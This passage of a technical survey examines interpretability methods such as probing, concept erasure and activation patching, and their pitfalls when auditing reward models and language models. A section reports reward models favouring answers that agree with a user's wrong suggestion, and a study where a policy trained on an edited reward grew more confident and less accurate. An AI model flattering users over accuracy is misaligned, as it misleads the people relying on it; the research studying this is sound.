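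Kumar and colleagues tested this problem on text classifiers they trained on examples in which the concept never varied. For a classifier that detected contradictions between sentences, the concept was the presence of negation words, which are common in contradictions. INLP reduced this classifier's accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the erasure. On two Twitter tasks with correlated data, accuracy fell below 60 percent. Someone using amnesic probing would have concluded that all three classifiers used the concept.

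A classifier may respond to a concept that never varied in its training data, as noted earlier for networks trained only on past-tense sentences. Kumar and colleagues therefore added an artificial task in which the classifier detected number words and the concept was sentence length, which they could change directly in the text. When the number-word and length labels agreed in 80 percent of the examples, INLP made the classifier more dependent on length. By the time its accuracy began to fall, changing the length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

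The usual control, removing random directions, does not reveal this error, because random directions are not selected for their correlation with the concept. Kumar and colleagues recommend applying the erasure to a model that ignores the concept. If that model's output changes, the auditor cannot trust the same erasure on the model under test.

An output measure can also change for a reason unrelated to the researcher's explanation. Punglia and colleagues edited Qwen2.5-7B to suppress language differences, which were supposed to interfere with its reasoning. One edit raised its accuracy on mathematics problems from 62.8 to 65.8 percent. But the share of answers in the language of the question fell from 99.8 to 80.6 percent, and the share that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6 to 53.8 percent. Switching the worked examples in the prompt to English or Chinese, without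 editing the model, often produced similar gains in accuracy and even larger drops in the share of answers in the right language.

### The edited hidden state is unlike any natural one

Even an edit that changes only the intended concept can produce a vector that no real text would produce. Suppose that natural hidden states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and so outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that replacing coordinates this way can produce vectors outside the natural range, whatever shape that range has, with few exceptions. They also measured three common kinds of edit in real models, including adding mean differences, and each moved the hidden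 states away from their natural distribution.

An ablation that moves a hidden state outside its natural range does no harm if the change does not affect later layers, but it can mislead if it activates a part of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which three units read a hidden state with four entries. Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and the network outputs "class A" if any unit is active. The third unit adds the first two entries and subtracts the last two, which gives zero or less for every natural input of either class.

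Adding the mean difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The third unit now outputs 0.5, the other two output zero, and the answer changes to A. The new answer came entirely from a unit that no natural input activates, so the change does not confirm that the network distinguishes the classes along the mean difference, even though it appears to. For the other class B input, (0, 0, 1, 1), the same edit activates the first unit, which natural class A inputs also activate. Both answers change to A, so the output alone does not show which unit changed the answer.

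An edit can also have no visible effect in the tested context but change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a value that represents the context. The edited input still gets the answer A when this value is below 0.75, but gets a third answer, C, when it is higher. Testing many contexts reduces the risk of missing such an effect but cannot remove it.

One partial remedy is to train the edit to produce vectors close to the average of natural hidden states that have the intended values. On artificial data, this cut the distance between the edited and natural distributions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the edits still produced the intended answer more than 99 percent of the time. Smaller deviations make hidden pathways less likely but do not rule them out.

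This remedy suits edits that replace one value of a concept with another. Erasure has no natural target, because every citation in the medical example is either real or fabricated. The auditor can instead write two versions of each answer, one with a real citation and one with a fabricated citation, and copy the hidden state from one run into the other.

### A patch can work through a dormant pathway

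Activation patching does this copying. If the auditor copies a component's whole activation, that activation at least comes from a real text. But researchers often want to find the exact direction that carries a concept, so they copy only the part of h along a unit vector v:

patched h = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Here h_A comes from the run that supplies the new value and h_B from the run that receives it. Makelov and colleagues show that this patch can produce the expected output even when v is not the direction the model uses.

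A simple example is a network that copies its input x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second entry plus the third. The first entry varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero. If the input is 1 and we patch in the value from an input of 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to unit length, the hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for an input of 5, although normally only the third entry carries the signal. The patch works by using the variation in the first entry to activate the second.

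The same thing can happen just before a linear reward head. In the invented medical case, where Δμ is orthogonal to w, let v point halfway between the two vectors. Patching along v from answers with fabricated citations into answers with real ones changes the average reward by

(v·Δμ)(w·v) = |Δμ||w|/2

where |Δμ| and |w| are the lengths of the vectors. If Δμ has length 4 and w has length 1, the reward changes by 2 points. Copying the entire hidden state changes the average by w·Δμ, which is zero.

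Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and stops just before saying whom John hands something to, the model continues with "Mary", which it does by tracking which name came first. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching along it produces the intended output, here "John". They searched both in an MLP that earlier work had found to contribute little and in the running sum after the same layer.

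| Patch | Reduction in the preference for the right name (percent) | Answers changed to the wrong name (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The part of that direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole running sum | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Direction found in the running sum | 140.7 | 74.8 |

Patching a single direction in the MLP has a large effect, although patching the whole activation slightly strengthens the correct answer. The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its input have no effect on its output. When Makelov and colleagues kept only the part of the direction outside those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared. They take this as evidence that the patch worked by combining an inactive direction with a disconnected one.

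Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They apply the same check to (0, 0, 1), the direction in the copying network that Makelov and colleagues accept as the true one. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this shorter vector changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the check would reject the true direction.

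This result depends on not scaling the vector to length 1. Makelov and colleagues define patching with unit vectors, and scaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1 gives the full output of 5. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) then passes too, because the part of it that affects the output points the same way. In a network with a single output, the check cannot distinguish the two directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in this example are artificial, since rotating the coordinates swaps the directions' roles. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so the check is more informative there.

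Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The model normally gets 91.6 percent of answers right, and the patch changed only 4.2 percent of answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Halving the model's preference for the right name need not change any answer. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the wrong name 0.495, halving the gap lowers the right name to 0.5025, and the model still answers correctly. Makelov and colleagues anticipated the objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component responsible for half the shift matters.

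Although they dispute the word, both sides find that a direction in the running sum after this layer carries the order of the names, and neither thinks GPT-2 keeps this information in the MLP. The practical lesson for an auditor is to patch the whole component as well as the chosen direction, and to test a trained direction on new examples. Wu and colleagues criticise a second experiment, on factual recall, for training each direction on a single pair of facts.

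### The concept is stored nonlinearly

An erasure can stop every linear probe from detecting a concept and still leave it fully available to the rest of the network. In the earlier example, two entries are each +1 or −1 at random, and the concept is present when they are equal. Δμ is zero, so LEACE changes nothing and a refitted linear probe can't detect the concept, but a later layer can still use it.

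The auditor can repeat the refit check with a small neural network, but passing this test does not guarantee complete erasure. Jiang cites earlier work in which an erasure prevented one kind of nonlinear probe from recovering the concept but did not prevent another. Jiang's own neural network probes outperformed linear ones by at most 0.75 percentage points at the layers that mattered most, though the difference reached 6 points in Mamba's first layer on Dyck-2. Jiang took these measurements on intact hidden states, so they show that a linear probe could read nearly everything before the erasure, but not whether nonlinear information remained after it.

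### The probe and the edit use different tensors

Software may expose several tensors (arrays of numbers, such as a hidden state) that look like the output of the same layer. In Jiang's setup, a Mamba layer returns its own update and the running sum from before that update as separate tensors. The hidden state after the layer is the two added together, so a researcher who saves only the second tensor gets the hidden state from one layer earlier. The resulting error was 31 percent of the vector's length in the middle of the network and over 90 percent at either end.

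For Pythia, the standard list of hidden states ends with a vector taken after the final normalisation, but an edit to the last layer changes the vector before normalisation. A probe fitted to one and an edit applied to the other therefore test different things, and the software gives no warning. Jiang had earlier concluded that no layer of pretrained Mamba was sensitive to removing a single direction. Once the mismatch was corrected, removing one direction at layer 19 lowered performance on Dyck-2 by 46 percent. The remedy is to use the same code to read and write the hidden state, and to confirm that writing back an unedited vector leaves the output unchanged.

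### Completeness and selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) proposes two measures of an edit's quality. Completeness is how fully the edit changes the intended concept, and selectivity is how well it preserves other concepts. This selectivity is a property of an edit, unlike the probe selectivity defined earlier.

Both measures use validation probes, which are trained on separate data and take no part in the edit. For an erasure, the ideal validation probe gives every value of the concept the same probability afterwards. With k possible values,

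completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × distance from equal probabilities

selectivity = 1 − (change in the probabilities for another concept) / (largest possible change)

The distance between two sets of probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. Suppose a validation probe for fabrication gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 after the erasure. Their distance from equal probabilities is 0.1, so completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. Suppose also that a probe for length gives 0.9 and 0.1 before the erasure and 0.7 and 0.3 afterwards. The change is 0.2 out of a possible 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.78.

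Canby and colleagues combine completeness and selectivity into a score called reliability, their harmonic mean, which is 0.79 here. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but leaves the concept in place. If the validation probe still assigns the concept a probability of 1, completeness is 0 and so is reliability.

They compared six methods on BERT, using sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The verb should agree with the subject, "boy", and "keys" is a distraction. The edits targeted the subject's grammatical number, and selectivity measured whether BERT still encoded the distracting noun's number. For the validation probes, they selected sentences in which the two nouns' numbers were independent, which avoids the correlation problem that Kumar and colleagues describe.

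Every method traded completeness against selectivity. None was reliable at all layers, but at every layer, replacing one value of the concept with another was more reliable than erasing the concept. Nonlinear edits worked better in early and middle layers, and linear edits in later ones. According to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), the trade-off arises because a more powerful edit can change the concept more completely but can also do more unintended damage.

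The scores are reliable only if the validation probes are. A probe can miss a nonlinear copy of the concept, and its output can be arbitrary when an edit moves the hidden state outside the range the probe was trained on. Selectivity covers only the other concepts the researcher thought to measure.

Low completeness tends to produce a false "ignored", and low selectivity a false "used". The table extends this to the other failures.

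| Failure | Usual wrong verdict | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The concept survives in other directions | Ignored | Train a new probe after the ablation |
| The model reads another copy | Ignored | Use dropout probes and edit other tokens and layers |
| The concept is stored nonlinearly | Ignored | Train new nonlinear probes |
| The probe and the edit use different tensors | Ignored | Read and write through the same code |
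| The erasure removes correlated information | Used | Fit it on balanced data and try it on a model that ignores the concept |
| The hidden state leaves its natural range | Used | Compare it with natural hidden states |
| A patch works through a dormant pathway | Used | Patch the whole component |

An edit outside the natural range may have no effect in the contexts the auditor happens to test. A mismatched tensor can damage the output by removing something unrelated to the concept. When an ablation leaves the concept in place, as on Dyck-2, even a large drop in accuracy is not evidence that the model needed the concept.

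## Measurements on real reward models

Nadaf examined Skywork and ArmoRM with the linear split of the score and with activation patching. The texts came from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected response. For the linear split, Nadaf used 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity.

### Two rankings of the same components

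In Skywork, the last MLP had one of the ten largest terms in at least 198 of the 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. The MLPs just before it were in the top ten almost as often. ArmoRM's last MLP was in the top ten in at least 192 pairs, but the components ranked after it varied more.

Nadaf also multiplied the running sum at every layer by w. In Skywork, the resulting difference between the preferred and rejected responses first reached half its final size about 90 percent of the way through the network. This measurement covers only the direction that the head uses, so the network may have computed the preference much earlier in other directions, where a probe could find it.

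For the patching test, Nadaf copied each component's activations from the run on the rejected response into the run on the preferred one and recorded the change in score. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between the size of a component's term and the size of its patching effect, across all 64 attention and MLP components.

| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
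| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.027 |

Each correlation comes from a single preference pair, the first one for that quality. The p-value for helpfulness in Skywork is 0.0002, but it is calculated across 64 components in one pair, so it can't show that the pattern holds for other pairs.

On that pair, patching the first MLP had the largest effect, 30.3 points, while patching the late MLPs with the largest terms had almost no effect. Nadaf's explanation is that other paths compensate when a late MLP changes, but nothing can replace the early layers. Compensation can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only the final normalisation and the head come after it.

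Differences in text length offer another explanation, because patching and the linear split then measure different changes. The software copies activations position by position and stops where the shorter text ends. If the rejected response is shorter, the last token of the preferred response keeps its own activations. The head reads only that token, so patching the last MLP can't change the score, however large the MLP's term is. If the rejected response is longer, the last token receives an activation from the middle of that response, whereas the linear split compares the two last tokens.

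The large early effects may also be misleading. Patching the first MLP mixes information about the words of one response into the processing of another. The resulting 30.3-point change is almost five times the average difference of 6.4 points between preferred and rejected helpfulness responses, and much of it may come from hidden states that no real text produces. A component's term still can't replace an intervention, but these six correlations are weak evidence about which components the two reward models depend on.

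### Six concept directions

Nadaf also estimated directions for six concepts from pairs of contrasting texts, using the mean difference scaled to length 1. Nadaf measured each direction's cosine with w, then added between −2 and 2 units of the direction to the hidden state and measured the slope of the score in reward points per unit.

| Concept | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | Slope ÷ cosine | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope |
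|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 | 0.074 | 0.0034 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 | −0.052 | −0.0032 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 | 0.080 | 0.0079 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 | 0.047 | 0.0040 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 | 0.062 | 0.0063 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 | 0.080 | 0.0063 |

The slope looks like causal confirmation of the cosine, but for Skywork it adds almost nothing. By default, the software adds the direction at the last layer, where only the normalisation and the head remain. If the normalisation divides by s, adding α units of a direction v changes the score by about

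α(w·v)/s = α × cosine × |w|/s

Dividing the slope by the cosine therefore gives |w|/s, which is the same for every concept. In Skywork the ratio stays between 2.82 and 2.95. At this layer any direction, even a random one, gives a nearly straight line, so the straight-line responses are not the strong sign that Nadaf takes them to be that the model represents the concepts linearly. An informative test would add the direction at a middle layer, so that the nonlinear layers above could respond to it.

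ArmoRM's ratios range from 0.05 to 0.10. Its cosines use the plain average of 19 objective vectors, but the reward depends on a mixture that changes with the prompt, so the algebra doesn't predict a constant ratio.

All six Skywork cosines are at least 15 times the typical size for random directions, so its head responds to whatever separates each set of contrasting texts, though this may not be the named concept. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both have positive cosines, so at least one of the contrasts probably includes something else that the head rewards. In small tests with matched wording, Skywork gave lower average scores to the more confident version (two pairs) and the longer version (three pairs), although its cosines for confidence and verbosity are positive.

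### Removing a direction just before the head

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) changed the texts themselves, which gives better evidence of what a whole reward model responds to. They tested three models from Skywork's newer V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and a 2023 OpenAssistant model built on the language model DeBERTa.

The test for length bias used questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Each question had an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer (477 words). The table shows how often, in percent, each model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one. The last two columns give the results after the edit described below.

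| Reward model | Concise | Verbose | Concise, edited | Verbose, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 84.5 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 81.9 | 75.5 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 75.3 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa doesn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, but it strongly favours longer text. The four newer models have the opposite bias and often score a concise wrong answer above a verbose right one. Their developers trained them on data chosen to reduce the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. However, the rewriting also adds explanation and may introduce mistakes, so it changes more than length.

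The edit is mean projection, applied just before the head. Fein and colleagues, who call it mechanistic reward shaping, remove the mean difference between verbose and concise answers, scaled to a unit vector p. For a linear head, this amounts to changing the weights once and leaving every hidden state alone:

r′ = w·(h − (p·h)p) + b = w′·h + b, where w′ = w − (w·p)p

The new weights are orthogonal to p, so the reward gap between verbose and concise answers is zero on the examples that supplied p. This follows from the algebra whatever the model has learned, so only results on other data are informative. The edit doesn't change the layers below the head, so a probe on the original hidden states would detect verbosity as well as before. Verbosity, which the head used before the edit, is still decodable but no longer has an average effect on the score.

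The second test compared direct answers with hedged ones that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Hedging the correct answer lowered its win rate against an incorrect one by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After Fein and colleagues removed the mean difference between hedged and direct answers, hedging changed the win rate by less than 4 points in every model.

This removal also revealed a weaker response that depended on whether the model could identify the correct answer, which a strong general penalty for hedging had hidden. Before the removal, Skywork V2 Llama almost always preferred the direct version of a correct answer on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. It did so in 99.7 percent of cases where it ranked the correct answer first and in 98.6 percent of cases where it did not. Afterwards, the figures were 65.4 and 33.7 percent. The drawback is that, even when the edited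 model ranked the correct answer first, it scored the hedged version above the direct one about a third of the time.

### Where the edit helped and where it did harm

Fein and colleagues took the length direction from the mathematics answers and applied it to RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark that covers many kinds of request. The table gives the rank correlation between reward and length, and the accuracy in percent.

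| Reward model | Length correlation before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.067 | 26.4 | 24.2 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 0.465 | 0.496 | 69.8 | 69.0 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 0.296 | 0.305 | 85.4 | 85.4 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.369 | 0.441 | 79.8 | 77.9 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 0.267 | 0.305 | 89.4 | 89.5 |

Average accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. DeBERTa's length correlation almost disappeared, but the correlation rose in all four newer models, significantly in AllenAI's. Fein and colleagues regard the increases as intended, because these models penalised verbose mathematics answers and the edit removes that penalty. On RewardBench 2, however, the models already gave longer answers higher scores, so the edit moved them further from neutral. The size and even the sign of a reward gap therefore depend on which texts an auditor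 chooses.

A later test used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. With 64 responses to each chat prompt and a direction estimated from similar prompts, the edit reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04. In comparisons adjusted for length, an automatic judge favoured the edited model's choices for four of the reward models, but for AllenAI's it favoured them only 46.2 percent of the time. On GSM8K, average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. Nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8 to 36.4 percent, while no other model changed by more than 0.2 points.

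Removing a direction can also discard useful information. Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured whether the reward models' preference for higher labels correlated with getting the question right. Removing the confidence directions lowered this correlation from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork V2 Llama and from 0.27 to 0.10 for AllenAI's model, but raised it from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork V2 Qwen 8B. Subtracting only half of the component along those directions avoided the loss in the first two models.

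The edit can even make the head respond to a concept that it previously ignored. For a second concept with mean difference Δμ₂, the new reward gap is

w′·Δμ₂ = w·Δμ₂ − (w·p)(p·Δμ₂)

Suppose the original gap for fabricated citations is zero, w·p is 2, and answers with fabricated citations lie 0.4 units lower along the length direction. After the edit, they score 0.8 points higher on average than answers with real citations. Before the edit, the head's lower reward for shorter answers cancelled a bonus for some other feature of these answers.

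*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes such removals as associational, meaning that they remove a statistical dependence measured on one collection of texts, not the feature's causal contribution. A policy trained on the edited reward produces different texts, in which the dependence may return or a related feature may replace the original one.

To demonstrate the second possibility, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the rewards from Skywork V2 Llama, minus a penalty for each token. The responses became shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty caused the shift. The experiment changed the reward directly instead of editing hidden states, but the risk applies to both methods. They also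 reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias and found none that reported the evidence needed to rule out this risk.

### Agreeing with a user who is wrong

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Fein and colleagues tested a simple form of it by adding a sentence to each question that had the user suggest an answer. They kept only questions for which the reward model scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion. The table shows the percentage of these questions on which each model then agreed with the user.

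| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |

The first column should be 0 and the second 100. All five models often fail on the first, even though they ranked the right answer first for the same questions. Since only the user's suggestion changed, this is direct evidence that the score depends on it. Correctness still affects the score in the four newer models, which favor agreement much more often when the user is right, but a wrong suggestion often outweighs it.

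Fein and colleagues then removed the mean difference between answers that agree with the user and answers that don't. This time they also measured agreement with helpful suggestions, meaning correct suggestions on questions that the model had got wrong. For Skywork V2 Qwen 8B on BIG-bench, a broad collection of tasks, agreement with wrong suggestions fell from 36.5 to 16.0 percent, and agreement with helpful ones fell further, from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. For AllenAI's model on GSM8K, agreement with wrong suggestions rose from 75.6 to 88.7 percent, while agreement with helpful ones fell from 96.3 to 27.6 percent.

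If agreeing with a user who is right shifts the hidden state in the same way as agreeing with a user who is wrong, removing the direction of that shift takes away the same bonus in both cases. To penalise only harmful agreement, a linear head needs another direction that separates the two.

Fein and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish agreement with correct suggestions from agreement with wrong ones. The AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.77, depending on the model, compared with more than 0.99 for length in four of the five models. The reward head may therefore lack a usable signal for this distinction, rather than failing to use one it has, as with fabricated citations.

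However, the classifiers may understate how much information about correctness the hidden states contain. They had to separate right from wrong answers across many questions, whereas a reward model only needs to rank answers to the same question. Hidden states could differ consistently between right and wrong answers within each question and still overlap when pooled across questions. Training a classifier on the differences in hidden states between answers to the same question would test this.

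Fein and colleagues report only correlations for the last bias, a possible preference for a particular language model's style. They measured how typical each response was of one model's writing compared with that of nine others. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to responses more typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. The reward models may favour its style, but responses that resemble its writing may also be better.

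### Probe accuracy and the trained policy

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues tested whether reward models whose hidden states encode a quality more clearly also train better policies. Such a link might seem to show that the reward uses the quality. They measured the encoding with MRMBench, their set of six probing tasks. They trained ten reward models, using two Llama models and five amounts of preference data, from 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons. They then used each reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO and measured how often the trained policy's responses beat the original policy's.

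For each of the six qualities, the correlation between probe accuracy and this win rate was above 0.8. Probe accuracy may therefore help developers choose a reward model before paying for a full training run. With only ten models, though, the estimates are imprecise. A correlation of 0.8 has a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 0.3 to 0.95.

More data and a larger base model could also produce these correlations by improving both the hidden states and the reward head. A quality could then become easier to decode without affecting the score. A better test would hold the data and base model fixed and change only how much the head responds to one quality. If the policy still improved in step with probe accuracy, the head's use of that quality could not explain the improvement.

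Wang and colleagues also use distances to clusters of hidden states to infer which qualities a reward relies on, a method they call inference-time probing. As explained earlier, those distances don't depend on the head's weights. Another problem is that the harmlessness clusters come from a dataset about safety, while the other five sets come from a general collection of helpful responses. In one of their examples, a refusal to explain how to make a pipe bomb lies close to the harmlessness clusters, but this may only mean that the text resembles the safety dataset in topic.

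The higher win rate that they got by using these distances in training doesn't show what the reward depends on either. During PPO, they discarded every response whose hidden state lay far from all the clusters. The resulting policy won 62.5 percent of comparisons, against 54.3 percent when they discarded the same number of responses at random. This shows that the choice of which responses to discard matters, but rewards are probably less reliable for unfamiliar responses, so removing them could help even if the distances revealed nothing about what the reward depends on. For a linear head, computing w·Δμ for each of the six qualities would test more directly whether the head uses them.

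### What a head gains from hidden states

A reward head can still respond to the meaning of a text in ways that its training examples never spelled out. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared reward models that have a linear head, which they call explicit, with implicit ones, which have none. An implicit reward model is a language model whose own probabilities supply the score:

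r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π₀ is the model before training on preferences. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to PPO, uses this formula to train a language model. The two kinds of reward model can start from the same model and use the same data and loss, so comparing them isolates the effect of how they compute the score.

Razin and colleagues first analyse a simple case in which the layers below stay frozen. Let h⁺ and h⁻ be the hidden states of a preferred and a rejected response, let d be the difference between their scores, and let η be the learning rate. One training step on this pair changes the head's weights by

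η(1 − σ(d))(h⁺ − h⁻)

The trained w is therefore its starting value plus a weighted sum of differences between preferred and rejected hidden states. The reward gap w·Δμ for a concept grows only if those differences tend to point along Δμ. If preferred and rejected responses contain fabricated citations equally often and otherwise don't differ along Δμ, the contributions cancel, and the head learns nothing about fabrication however clearly h encodes it. A head can also respond to something labelers never noticed, because anything that moves h in a direction they rewarded raises the score.

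For the same reason, an explicit model can recognise a familiar meaning in new words. In a controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to prefer responses that agreed with a statement, using four fixed phrasings of agreement and four of disagreement. Both ranked the original phrasings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right 100 percent of the time, but the implicit models were right only about 2 percent of the time. Implicit training raises the probability of particular words, which can lower the probability of other words that would work equally well in the same place.

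Here the head uses information that a probe could also find, because the paraphrases share little with the training responses except their meaning. The advantage is smaller on realistic data. Razin and colleagues trained all the layers of models on UltraFeedback, a large set of chat preferences, and on mathematics problems, then measured how often the models ranked new pairs correctly. The table gives average accuracy in percent over six base models.

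| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat responses | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New mathematics responses | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in other wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Explicit models do better than implicit models when the wording changes, but not when the subject changes. After training on chat, explicit models score about 10 points lower than implicit models on mathematics and code. After training on mathematics, both kinds score close to chance on chat and code.

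Even explicit models lose almost 9 points when someone paraphrases or translates the chat responses, so their scores still depend partly on wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to identify features of a reward model that are unstable when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. It then uses these features to detect and reduce preference reversals without changing the model's weights.

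## Language models whose hidden states and answers disagree

The last layer of a language model is linear too, but it gives a score to every token in the vocabulary instead of a single reward. Write u_Yes and u_No for the rows of the output matrix that score the tokens "Yes" and "No". The model prefers Yes to No by the margin

m = (u_Yes − u_No)·h

The difference u_Yes − u_No takes the place of the reward head's w, so the earlier algebra still holds for a choice between two tokens at the last layer. A concept shifts the average margin by (u_Yes − u_No)·Δμ, and a probe may recover the concept even when this product is zero.

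Early in training, some of this mismatch comes from the output matrix. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examines saved copies of the Pythia models from different stages of pretraining. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe could distinguish singular from plural subjects before the model's output layer reliably favoured the matching verb. In Pythia-1B, applying the finished model's output matrix to hidden states from step 1,000 raised accuracy on the verb from 80.0 to 92.5 percent, although the gain depends on how one aligns the coordinates of the two copies.

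Outside this narrow case, checking a single vector isn't enough to determine whether a model uses a concept. GPT-2 Small's output matrix responds to almost every direction in h, so a change that doesn't affect the choice between Yes and No will usually change the score of some other token. The model also generates each token based on the ones before it, so a concept with no effect on the first word of an answer may change the tenth. Most studies probe a middle layer, and later layers can amplify or cancel what the probe found.

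### The truthfulness gap

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of the gap between how accurately a probe identifies true answers and how accurately the model itself answers. They used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions designed around common misconceptions, and paired each question with true and false reference answers. They fitted a linear probe to the output of each attention head in LLaMA 7B, and the best probe classified 83.3 percent of held-out question-answer pairs correctly. The post announcing the paper reports 30 percent accuracy when the model wrote its own answers, but the paper gives the gap as 40 percentage points.

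Neither figure compares equivalent tasks. The probe classifies a supplied answer, so guessing would be right about half the time, while a model that has to write an answer has no such baseline. Li and colleagues also split the question–answer pairs at random, which can put answers to the same question in both the training and validation sets, and they picked the best head by its validation accuracy.

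In a second, more informative experiment, Li and colleagues shifted the outputs of the attention heads with the most accurate probes along the truthful direction at every token the model generated. This raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5 to 65.1 percent for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions. Part of such a gain can come from evasion, because the benchmark counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and they report that stronger shifts made answers less helpful. Still, a large enough shift in this direction did change the text. They make no claim about how the shift works inside the model.

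*Structured but Silent* (2026) compares how well a probe and the model itself label queries by the capabilities needed to answer them. In 29.6 percent of queries for Llama 3.1 8B, the probe got all three labels right and the model's written classification did not. The reverse happened in 3.6 percent. The probe had an advantage because it learned from a labelled training set, while the model saw only four examples in its prompt.

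### A probe and a Yes or No from the same run

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, read both answers off a single run. Their questions come from CLadder, a benchmark of short stories with questions about cause and effect. In 80 of them the story contradicts common sense, for instance by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. They define the gap as

gap = (accuracy of the probe) − (accuracy of the model's own Yes or No)

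They fitted the probe and chose its layer using only stories that agree with common sense. The table gives results, in percent, for stories that contradict common sense, across models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe at the chosen layer | At least 96.9 |
| Model's own Yes or No | 35.0 to 52.5 |
| Probe at layers 8 and 16, fixed in advance | Above 91.9 |
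| Model's output layer applied directly to the probed layer | 50.0 to 58.3 |
| Questions whose right answer is Yes | 47.5 |

The gap is about 50 points and does not shrink in larger models. The last row rules out the possibility that the model always gives the same answer and the labels are imbalanced. A control probe trained on shuffled labels scored 30 to 36 points lower than the real one. This implies that the control probe was at least 61 percent accurate on meaningless labels, so the probe could fit some of the data without any causal signal.

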